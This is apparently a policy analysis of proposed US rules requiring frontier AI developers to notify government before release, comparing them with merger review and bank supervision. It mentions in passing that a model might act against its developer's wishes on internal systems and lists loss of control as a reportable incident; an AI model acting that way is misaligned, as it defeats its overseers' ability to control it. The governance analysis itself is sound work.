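At least 21 days before introducing such a model into interstate or foreign commerce, the provider would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to it, including the weights, the configuration files and the software needed to run it. This goes much further than a merger filing, because the provider would be giving an intelligence agency access to its most valuable asset. The bill would also let operators of critical infrastructure test models in a secure environment run by the NSA before the models are released.

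Under the bill, the NSA could not stop a release. Its director would share guidance for "voluntary vendor actions", and the developer could ignore it. King & Spalding notes that release does not depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and that the bill makes no provision for tests that take longer than 21 days or for disagreements over the results. Section 3 also leaves "introduces into interstate or foreign commerce" undefined, so it is unclear whether the 21 days would come before a limited release to partners or only before public release.

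The penalty for failing to give access would be at least $100,000 a day, and the text sets no upper limit. NIST's director would refer violations to the Attorney General, who would have to give the provider seven days to comply before taking action. The provider could comply by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access, but a company that had published the weights could not really withdraw the model.

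Once a provider has violated the access duty, the fine runs for every day that its model is available without the NSA's guidance, and the bill sets no deadline for that guidance. A developer that gave access on time would owe nothing, whether or not the NSA ever replied. But one that gave access late and kept its model on the market would have to keep paying until the NSA had finished. For that developer, the supposedly voluntary guidance would work much like approval, which Warner may not have intended.

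S. 5061 would also create a public registry and require providers to register a frontier model there before introducing it into commerce. The daily fine applies to the access duty, not to registration. King & Spalding judged at the end of July that the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended. If the current Congress does not enact it before its term expires on 3 January 2027, a member would have to reintroduce it.

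### The FRONTIER Act

The other bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored in the U.S. House of Representatives by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would bring much of the state model into federal law and create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive the reports and write the detailed rules. It faces the same 3 January deadline.

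The bill divides developers into three tiers. The lowest tier covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Counting spending as well as revenue helps the bill cover young companies that can afford an enormous training run before they have many customers. A company that had spent $2 billion on AI development and earned $100 million over three years would be a large developer under this bill, but not under California law.

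Developers in all three tiers would have to publish a transparency report before or at deployment, as in the states. They could remove trade secrets and security details from the public version but would have to send the Under Secretary the full text, whereas SB 53 only requires developers to keep the full text for five years. Under the federal bill, a developer that deploys a model to partners who must keep it secret for security reasons could delay publishing the report until the first ordinary deployment, provided that the Under Secretary gets the report by the time the partners get the model.

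Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, including theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. Officials could therefore learn that an unreleased model had been stolen before anyone used it to cause harm.

Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, pay for an annual outside audit of whether they follow it, and register each year. Operating without a current registration would carry a fine of $10,000 a day. They would send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. Very large developers would also need a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. That organization would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every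 six months, so the developer could not edit the findings first.

Most violations of the reporting duties would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. Unlike the penalties in California and New York, this one would also apply to the smallest tier. The US Attorney General could sue, as could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the confidential reports.

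The sponsors had published an earlier version in June, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares that draft with the state laws. The draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident, did not require companies to register, and would have barred states for three years from regulating model development. By July the sponsors had shortened the deadline to 72 hours and added a registration requirement. Both changes bring the bill closer to New York's law. The sponsors also removed the three-year limit on pre-emption, the power of federal law to displace state law.

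Section 9 of the July bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the section's targets, though "new" could be read to exclude duties already in law. If the clause works as the sponsors intend, the federal duties would replace the state ones.

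### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the House bill goes well beyond the state laws. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model if the Secretary found that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover development, deployment or internal use, so it could reach a model the developer had not yet released. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to modified versions and to new models trained largely on the original's outputs.

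The Secretary first issues a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip both if the danger is too close, and must then explain why in writing. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding based on the current facts.

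Suppose a developer receives a provisional order on 1 March. It has until 11 March to apply for a hearing. If it applies on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order cannot last beyond 15 April, so a decision on 10 April leaves five days to issue a final order. A final order issued just before 15 April could run until mid-July, so the developer could face restrictions for about four and a half months before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding.

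For the first part of that time, the developer could ask a court to lift the order only on constitutional grounds. After a final order, it could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

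This is a severe power, but it has more safeguards than the one Commerce used against Anthropic in June. Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Under section 8, even a provisional order would have to state its preliminary basis, describe the dangerous circumstances, set a timetable for compliance, and give the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary would also have to send Congress a copy within three days.

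Section 8 would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. This probably would not have prevented the June order. Lutnick cited laws about technology that could serve intelligence purposes, and a later Secretary could do the same and argue that the restriction was not based on catastrophic risk.

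### When each government would hear of a model

The table compares the duties by timing. "Release" here means the first deployment to outside users, which may be a limited one.

| Instrument | Status, early December 2026 | Required notice before release | Due by release | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Yes: training plans, security and test results | Nothing separate | Ongoing |
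| EU AI Act, Article 52 | In force | Usually: within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 operations | Nothing under this article | Serious incidents, under a separate article |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | No | Model report to the AI Office, or up to 15 working days later with an interim version | Updates and incidents |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No | Public transparency report | Internal-use summaries, normally quarterly; incidents within 15 days |
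| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | No, but the company must register | Public transparency report | Internal-use summaries, normally quarterly; incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | No, but the company must register | Public transparency report | Annual audit; incidents within 72 hours |
| S. 5061 | Bill | Yes: NSA access at least 21 days before, and entry in a registry | Nothing further | No regular reports under section 3 |
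| FRONTIER Act | Bill | No, but large developers must register | Public transparency report, or a confidential one for some partner releases | Internal-use summaries, normally quarterly; incidents within 72 hours |

A report at first deployment can still give some advance notice of a general launch if the developer releases the model in stages. For example, OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 came 13 days before the public release. But the developer chooses whether to have a limited release, and a developer that goes straight to the public gives no advance notice under the state laws.

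The quarterly summaries are the other possible source of early warning. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months after training it, long enough for at least two summaries if a duty like California's had existed and the company had assessed the risks of internal use. A developer that moved from internal use to launch in six weeks could easily do so between two summaries. That gap would also weaken the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, because the Secretary cannot suspend work on a model without knowing about it. The bill partly addresses this for very large developers, whose verification organisation would have seven days to report if new capabilities undermined its earlier assessment, and 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. Smaller developers would have no such body, so the Secretary would depend on their own reports, whistleblowers or chance.

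## The argument for telling government before release

Most of these laws let a developer report on a new model on the day it comes out. The argument for an earlier notice has four premises:

- some releases are hard to undo;
- the government would not otherwise learn enough in time;
- it can do something useful with the notice;
- the benefit exceeds the cost of delay.

The argument applies to a model only if all four conditions hold for it. They hold fairly well for some models and dangers, and are doubtful for others.

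### Are releases hard to undo?

Congress passed the HSR Act because the government kept failing to reverse mergers it had shown to be illegal. The best-known example in the debate was El Paso Natural Gas, then the only company supplying gas to California. Pacific Northwest Pipeline had spare gas and wanted to sell it there, so El Paso bought the company. The Justice Department sued. Seven years later the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give up the business "without delay", but El Paso took another ten years to do so.

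Appeals account for part of that decade, according to the procedural history in *United States of America v. El Paso Natural Gas Company* (US District Court for the District of Colorado, 1972). The Supreme Court set aside a settlement and insisted on complete divestiture, and the lower court's next decree also went back to it on appeal. Meanwhile, El Paso earned an estimated $10 million a year from the company it had bought illegally, so it had little reason to hurry. William Baer, then head of the FTC's competition bureau, recounted the case in a 1996 speech that the FTC published.

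Baer also cited a study showing that from 1956 to 1971 the government challenged 167 mergers but asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the companies apart until trial, in only 50. Baer concluded that the agencies had found close to 70% of the problem mergers too late. That may overstate the case, because the agencies could have had other reasons for not asking. The evidence on remedies is stronger. The government won about 90% of its merger cases in roughly the same period, yet a scholar named Elzinga judged the remedy unsuccessful or deficient in 90% of the cases he studied. He found only four that succeeded, and in three of those the government had stopped the merger before it closed.

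Companies also seem to fight harder once a deal has closed. In a 2012 speech on the FTC's record, Commissioner Thomas Rosch counted nine recent challenges to completed mergers, four of which went to litigation, compared with six of 39 challenges to pending mergers. He attributed the difference to the fact that unwinding a finished deal costs companies more, which gives them more reason to resist. His explanation is plausible, though the numbers are small.

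How far this carries over to AI depends on how the developer releases the model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of possible limits on AI development, notes that weights are software that people can copy and distribute at will. The premise therefore clearly holds for published weights, but it is much weaker for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

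It does not disappear, though. An attacker who has used a hosted model to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw after the model is withdrawn. Withdrawal also becomes more expensive as customers build products on a model. Fable 5 had been out for only three days. A developer whose model thousands of businesses had relied on for a year would probably resist withdrawal much more, like Rosch's merged companies.

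### Would government find out anyway?

Advance notice is not much use to an agency that lacks time and information. The FTC learned this from a merger reporting programme it started in 1969, when it had no authority to make companies wait. Baer said that even when the FTC knew of a deal, the companies had no incentive to supply information quickly or delay closing, and the agency usually ran out of time to prepare a case. Congress therefore added the waiting period and the second request in 1976.

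Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, writes that a year earlier, governments would first hear of a powerful new AI model from the company's blog post. That is no longer true of the leading American developers, which have let federal testers try models before release. Belfield's description now applies mainly to developers outside those arrangements, and to any that might leave them.

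Governments can also learn something about frontier training without asking developers. Belfield points out that a one-gigawatt computing cluster makes economic sense only for training a frontier model, and that satellite images can show its gas turbines or its connection to a power plant. From this a government can infer that somebody is probably training a large model, but not what the model will be able to do.

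Even the developer may not know everything its model can do. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early case for government oversight, that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected. A filing can contain only what the company has found, so a filing alone would sometimes omit the most important information. This is a reason to give government testers access to the model as well.

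### What could government do with the notice?

A government can use a warning to prepare for a release or to try to stop it. Preparing takes much less legal power.

Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. If the companies that maintain widely used programs get it a month before everyone else, they can use it to find and fix flaws in their own code and send out updates. Attackers who later get the model will find fewer easy targets. This doesn't require anyone to block the release. However, Anderljung and colleagues observe that defenders gain an advantage only if they can find and patch flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Many organisations are slow to install updates, so a month would probably help a large software company more than a small hospital.

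Belfield lists other preparations, including police plans for criminal misuse, changes in schools, and retraining for workers. Outside testers could also plan their work better if they knew when training would end. Most of this planning requires dates and a rough idea of the model's abilities, not the developer's most valuable secrets.

Preparation is less promising against biological weapons, because a month is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. If a model could help someone make a new pathogen, early notice would be useful mainly when the developer then improved the safeguards or somebody could delay or block the model's release.

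Merger review and bank supervision give officials quite different powers to stop or delay a company's plans. To block a merger, antitrust agencies have to persuade a judge that it is likely to reduce competition substantially. According to the Cato Institute's *Premerger Notification*, the bill that Senators Hart and Scott introduced in March 1975 would have let the agencies halt a merger until the end of the case merely by certifying to a court that the public interest required it. The Act that passed gives them time to seek an injunction instead.

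The threat of a lawsuit is often enough to stop a merger. Questar, the only company transporting natural gas to Salt Lake City, planned to buy half of its one possible competitor. The FTC authorised a suit in late 1995, and the companies dropped the deal. The matter took months, which Baer contrasted with the 17 years the El Paso case took. He was defending a law that his own bureau enforced, and two cases prove little, but the facts were similar enough to make the comparison useful.

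Bank supervisors can put pressure on a bank directly, through its rating, its pending applications and their own enforcement proceedings, without asking a judge for an injunction. They can act on a broad judgement that a practice is unsafe, before it has caused a loss, and can return to it as often as they like. An antitrust agency must meet a narrower legal test and usually gets only one good opportunity to intervene in each deal.

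Bank supervision is faster and more flexible than merger review, but it is harder to check. When an antitrust dispute reaches court, outsiders can read the evidence and the reasoned decision. A supervisor's demand usually stays confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was sensible.

Federal officials have neither set of powers over AI. No federal statute sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release, so officials would have no obvious grounds for asking a court to block a release when a waiting period ended. They also lack the established legal authority over developers that bank supervisors have over banks, which is partly why they turned to export controls in June. A law that copied only the merger form and the waiting period could still help defenders prepare, but it would leave out the court power that made the wait effective. To stop a release, the law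 would need an additional power, such as the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to grant that power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, he proposed a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would have to test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a deployment that posed unacceptable risks, but only in those four areas and with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Two days later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models with no such scheme in place.

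Amodei said his company had previously asked only for transparency because in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have missed the important ones. He thinks Mythos Preview changed this by showing that the cyber risk was real. He also accepts that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage, which favours acting early. But he accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, which is a reason to doubt that an agency would act well.

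Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the CEO's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington at the time. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was more confident about some parts of its framework than others. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a plan in which the evaluator could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's plan because most of what it would need, including the threshold definitions and the institutions to do the assessing, did not yet exist. Anthropic's plan needs much the same things, and mistakes would matter more under it because a failed test could keep a model off the market.

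### Is the benefit worth the delay?

The burden of reporting is separate from the burden of waiting, and smaller. Belfield argues that reporting takes little work, because a company about to start a huge training run already knows when, where and how it will run it, and writing this down would take a small fraction of the money and time spent on the run. While a release waits, the developer loses sales, and users, including people defending computer networks, go without a better tool.

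If waiting costs C and the review has a probability p of averting a loss L, the wait is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C. To take invented figures, if a delay costs $200 million and the possible loss is $20 billion, the review must avert that loss in more than one release in 100. If one model in 20 would otherwise cause such a loss, and reviewers catch and fix half of these, p is 2.5% and the wait is worthwhile. If they catch and fix only one in ten, p falls to 0.5% and the wait is not worthwhile. The result depends as much on the reviewers' skill as on how dangerous the models are.

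Merger review also makes many companies wait for the sake of a few important cases. Baer, an FTC official, estimated that the agency's action on one merger between money-transfer companies saved consumers $15 million to $30 million a year. He was judging his own agency's work, but outsiders can at least compare his estimate with prices. AI has no comparable record. The most relevant public example, Fable 5, is hard to interpret because it is unclear whether the government's testers missed anything important before launch. The premise seems plausible for a short wait and a very capable model, but nobody has shown it to be true.

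### Harm may begin before release

A model can cause harm while only its developer's employees are using it. Someone might steal it, or it might act against its developer's wishes on the company's own systems. In remarks quoted on the website of the advocacy group Encode, Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that many of the most concerning risks come from internal use, and that extra barriers to release "would do nothing to solve that problem". Such barriers would also lengthen the time a company has an advanced model that independent experts cannot examine.

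This is a strong objection to making release the only trigger. Two of Amodei's four risks, loss of control and automated AI research, could arise entirely inside a company, but he proposed a power over deployment. The US House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) likewise defines "deploy" to cover only supply to third parties, though it deals with internal risks through separate confidential summaries.

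The natural reply is to require notice earlier, at the start of training or of internal use. Outsiders would then learn about the model sooner, without delaying anything. But the developer would know less about the model at that point, so the notice would probably need a later update.

### A waiting period may restrain speech

The First Amendment makes American courts very reluctant to allow prior restraints, orders that forbid speech before it happens. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as requiring the government to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

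Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In the 1990s a programmer named Bernstein challenged an export rule that required a licence to publish his encryption software. A district court agreed that software could be speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a model, but not the model's weights. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues more broadly that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and guardrails.

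Courts can uphold a licensing system even if they treat a release as speech. Mark and Scher list four safeguards it would need: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. They add that courts might apply a less demanding standard to tests aimed at dangerous conduct rather than at a model's opinions, though they concede that the two are hard to separate because models act mostly by producing text.

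A waiting period modeled on merger review fits these safeguards fairly well, because it ends unless the filer still owes information or a judge extends the ban, and the agency has to prove its case. An approval requirement modeled on banking fits less well, because the applicant has to satisfy the agency. A secret threshold like the one in Executive Order 14409 would also be hard to reconcile with clear standards if the review became mandatory.

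Requiring companies to notify the government, but not to wait before release, avoids prior restraint but raises the problem of compelled speech. California passed a law requiring online businesses to assess how new services might harm children and plan how to reduce those risks. The state argued that the reports were confidential, but in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit replied that the First Amendment may apply even when a company has to disclose something only to the government. The court held that the reporting requirement was probably unconstitutional, partly because it made companies "opine on potential harm to children".

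Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, advise legislators drafting public disclosure laws to ask for facts instead of judgements. They discuss xAI's suit against another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block that law but applied a stricter test than courts have usually applied to factual disclosures, and xAI appealed. The advice seems sensible for confidential filings too. Training dates, compute and test scores would be safer to demand than a developer's opinion about the chance of a catastrophe, though the government may want that opinion most.

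### Delay may favour incumbents or foreign rivals

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture". According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he complains that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only it can easily follow. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to established drug companies designing an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market.

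Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's framework would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Most start-ups would therefore be exempt. But the thresholds would not help a large company that wants to publish a model's weights. The company could not reverse the release if ordered to, so officials would have reason to demand much more proof beforehand.

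In a public exchange with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei described concentrating AI through regulation or distributing it widely as a "false choice". He noted that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power. They do, but that does not show how his own proposal would affect competitors. Regulatory capture is a serious objection to a power to approve or block models, but a much weaker objection to a duty to notify, which places little burden on a large developer and gives officials no decision to make in anyone's favour.

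The concern about foreign rivals also depends on the length of the wait. A second opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *The real AI doomsday scenario?*, argues that open models are key to winning the technology race. An American waiting period would not slow a Chinese developer, and stopping an American model would achieve little if people could download a similar Chinese one. But a few weeks' notice would change the race only if the American lead were that short.

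### Voluntary sharing may be enough

Developers already share a good deal with government without a statute. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, corrected a press report that Britain requires review before release. Companies voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute test their models before release because they find the tests useful. A legal duty could make them more guarded, with lawyers deciding what to hand over.

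The American experience of 2026 is weaker evidence for the voluntary approach than it appears. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes a threat of export controls, so the companies' cooperation does not show what they would do if they could refuse safely. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether the risks now justify mandatory testing of some models.

A voluntary system is also likely to fail in the cases that matter most. A developer has the strongest reason to skip a review when it expects the tests to go badly or when a rival is about to launch. Congress found the same pattern in mergers before 1976, when the companies with the most suspect deals had the most to gain from closing them quickly and in secret.

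## Which developers and models would have to file

If Congress made advance notice compulsory, the law would have to define who must file. Merger law ties the duty to an event, so a company files only when it is about to make a large purchase. Bank regulation ties its heavier duties to size, so a bank above a certain size must report regularly whether or not it does anything new. The AI laws mix the two approaches. In California, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and developers above a revenue threshold must also send the state quarterly summaries.

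### The merger tests

Whether a deal must be filed under the HSR Act depends on its size and, for medium-sized deals, on the size of the companies. The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) gives the current dollar amounts. A deal that leaves the buyer holding $133.9 million or less of the target's shares or assets needs no filing. Above $535.5 million, the parties must file whatever their size, unless an exemption applies. Between those figures, they must file only if one side has annual sales or total assets of at least $267.8 million and the other has at least $26.8 million. Each side must count everything its ultimate parent controls, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees*, so a very large company cannot qualify as a small one by buying through a subsidiary.

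Suppose a company with $5 billion in sales pays $200 million for a smaller one. Both must file if the target has $40 million in assets, but neither must if it has $15 million in assets and sales. This can exempt a valuable company whose main assets are patents or trade secrets that do not appear on its balance sheet. Wollmann notes in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that purchases of such companies may escape notification until they reach the higher deal threshold. A young AI developer whose main asset is a model it trained itself might look small for the same reason.

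Congress set the original deal threshold at $15 million in 1976 and did not index it, so economic growth and inflation brought in more deals every year. A 2000 amendment raised it to $50 million and tied it to gross national product from 2005. The FTC now revises the figures every January. Congress also let the FTC define terms and exempt deals unlikely to harm competition, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2021) points out. The exemptions cover hotels without casinos, some coal, oil and gas reserves, purchases made only for investment, and transfers within one corporate group. An AI law could similarly exempt large models built for a narrow, harmless purpose, such as weather forecasting.

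### The bank tiers

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter standards for every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law raised that threshold in two stages, according to a Federal Reserve notice. The law immediately exempted companies with less than $100 billion. Eighteen months later, the automatic threshold rose to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply individual standards to companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* counted five domestic banks in the exempted group and 11 in the group left to the Federal Reserve's discretion.

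Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, which put it in the discretionary range. People disagree about whether the older rules would have saved it, but its failure set off a wider panic, so a bank well below the automatic threshold could endanger others.

The Federal Reserve had by then stopped relying on size alone. In 2019 it sorted banks with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories, using risk indicators such as cross-border activity and dependence on short-term funding, according to the ABA Banking Journal. A bank enters the second-strictest category with $700 billion in assets, or with only $100 billion if it has more than $75 billion in cross-jurisdictional activity (National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*).

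These thresholds do not adjust automatically. The *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026) calculates that the $700 billion threshold would be about $1 trillion had it grown with the economy since 2019, and objects that banks are moving into stricter categories without becoming riskier. Regulators have responded with some large corrections. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold for its "heightened standards" from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight (Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026)). The Federal Reserve also plans to raise thresholds, according to an October report (Berry's *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (2026)), and is considering adjusting its fixed-dollar figures every five years (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal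 and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026)). The yearly adjustment of merger thresholds seems the better model, because small, predictable changes give companies less to lobby over.

### What happened when the merger threshold rose

The 2000 amendment took effect in February 2001 and exempted many deals from filing at once, without changing which mergers were legal. This gave economists an unusually clear way to measure the effect of a filing threshold. Wollmann studied the effects in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), using more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011.

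Wollmann divided the mergers into those that the amendment newly exempted and those large enough to need a filing both before and after it. He then divided each group into "horizontal" mergers, between companies in the same industry, and all others. For each group, he measured how much horizontal mergers rose relative to other mergers, then subtracted the figure for the larger deals from the figure for the newly exempt ones. He made this comparison because fewer companies merged after 2001 for general economic reasons, which would distort a simple count before and after. In one version, which leaves out deals above $150 million, the relative rise was 293 a year for newly exempt deals and 58 for the rest, a difference of 235. His main estimate, which uses deals of all sizes, is 324 additional horizontal mergers a year.

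The agencies largely stopped looking at the exempted deals. Wollmann (2018), in *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*, gives these yearly averages:

| Newly exempt deals | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 |

The FTC and DOJ could still legally challenge any of these mergers, but they mostly did not hear of them in time. Wollmann attributes the additional horizontal mergers to competitors who would have been deterred by scrutiny but went ahead once they no longer had to report the deal. Over ten years, the additional mergers involved companies with about $50 billion in revenue.

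The 2019 study excluded deals with undisclosed prices, about 60% of the total. Wollmann later examined those deals and found a similar rise in horizontal mergers. Deals with undisclosed prices also grew by nearly 50% relative to the others, which suggests that some companies withheld prices to avoid the agencies' attention.

None of this proves that the additional mergers did harm. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objects that the industry codes Wollmann used are far broader than real markets, so two companies with the same code may not compete. Some of the deals may have been useful ones that legal costs had previously discouraged. The study also provides little evidence about blocked mergers, which were rare both before the change (13 a year) and after it (nine). Wollmann conceded that his results could not show where the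 threshold should be.

Later work has partly answered the objection. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2024) compared purchases of publicly traded companies just above and just below the threshold. The combined companies cut research spending and patenting more after unreported mergers than after reported ones, and their competitors became more profitable. If the unreported mergers had only made the companies more efficient, competitors should have done worse.

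The most direct evidence of harm comes from American kidney dialysis clinics, where Wollmann could measure patients' health. In a study summarised in Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, he found that exempting a merger from notification cut the likelihood of enforcement by about 90%. After unreported purchases that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by two percentage points from 86%. He estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million. That cost excludes what the companies would have spent on the filings, but the benefits would far exceed the total even if that spending were large.

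The most useful finding for AI is that a small deal can do serious damage in a small market. Buying a clinic worth a few million dollars matters a great deal if it is one of two in town. A small model could likewise be dangerous in one field and unremarkable in all others. President Biden's 2023 order allowed for this by setting a compute threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The FRONTIER Act has no such threshold. It covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so it would not cover a specialised biology model of any size.

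The deterrence finding applies less well to AI releases, because officials can sue over an illegal merger but have no clear grounds to sue over a release.

### Training compute

Training compute is the most predictable trigger for filing because a developer can estimate it before the run starts, from the chips it will use and how long they will run. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an analysis of the definitions in several laws and bills, notes that compute is also fairly easy to measure and verify.

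Compute is less closely tied to risk. More compute tends to produce more capable models, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous, but both patterns have many exceptions. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy 2026), a governance consultant calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". She points out that tuning with little compute can change what a model can do without taking it over the threshold.

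Compute thresholds also become outdated in two opposite ways. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford a run of 10^26 operations, including some whose models are no longer remarkable. Better training methods also let developers reach a given ability with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, far below the threshold. Merger law mostly has to raise its thresholds to keep up with growth and inflation. There is no obvious index for adjusting a compute threshold, because it may become too low for one purpose and too high for another.

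In drafting California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, legislators first tried to cover capable models trained with less compute, and then to exempt models as computing became cheaper. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute to be expected to match what such a model could do in 2024. The final version dropped that alternative and covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

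The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, leaves adjustment of the thresholds to the new Under Secretary, who must review them at least every two years but may only raise them. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but those advances are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold. If dangerous models began to appear below 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. The EU's approach is more sensible because the Commission can change its threshold and can designate a model below it.

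### Revenue and spending

A developer can easily determine its size from its accounts, though a fast-growing one may cross a threshold between the start of training and release. The FRONTIER Act handles this by testing size on the first day of each month, using the previous 36 months. Dollar thresholds become outdated over time but could be indexed, as the merger thresholds are.

A company's size is a reasonable basis for continuing duties such as audits, because it helps indicate whether the company can afford to comply and how many people its products reach. But size is weak evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous, so it is a poor reason to exempt a company from notice altogether. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June discussion draft of the federal bill applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. It would therefore have missed a well-funded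 laboratory that had not yet sold anything. The July version rightly removed that condition from the lowest tier.

### Measured capability

A capability trigger applies when a model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting flaws in well-defended software. It tracks risk more closely than a compute or revenue trigger can. However, the developer cannot be sure whether a model meets it until the model has been trained and tested. The result may also depend on how hard the testers try, since a model may score much higher with better tools and more time per task.

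The secret threshold in Executive Order 14409 makes it even harder to predict which models would be covered. De Mooy suggests borrowing from export controls, under which officials for decades published figures such as the key lengths of encryption products but kept their assessment methods secret. The government could publish the kinds of ability that matter and a preliminary figure, and classify only the detailed tests.

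A capability threshold stays useful longer than a compute threshold, because the ability to break into a power company's network is dangerous however little compute went into training. The capability threshold still needs review, because delaying a model achieves less if a comparable one is already free to download. Under a "state-of-the-art" threshold, which the White House framework reportedly uses, a model stops qualifying once a better one appears, even if people are no better protected against it.

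### Type of release

A trigger based on how a model will be released doesn't go out of date, and the developer knows its own release plans. The trigger also closely tracks one part of risk, whether anyone can undo the release. But it doesn't measure what the model can do. People publish the weights of a great many models, nearly all of them harmless, and requiring a federal filing for each would make the few important filings hard to find.

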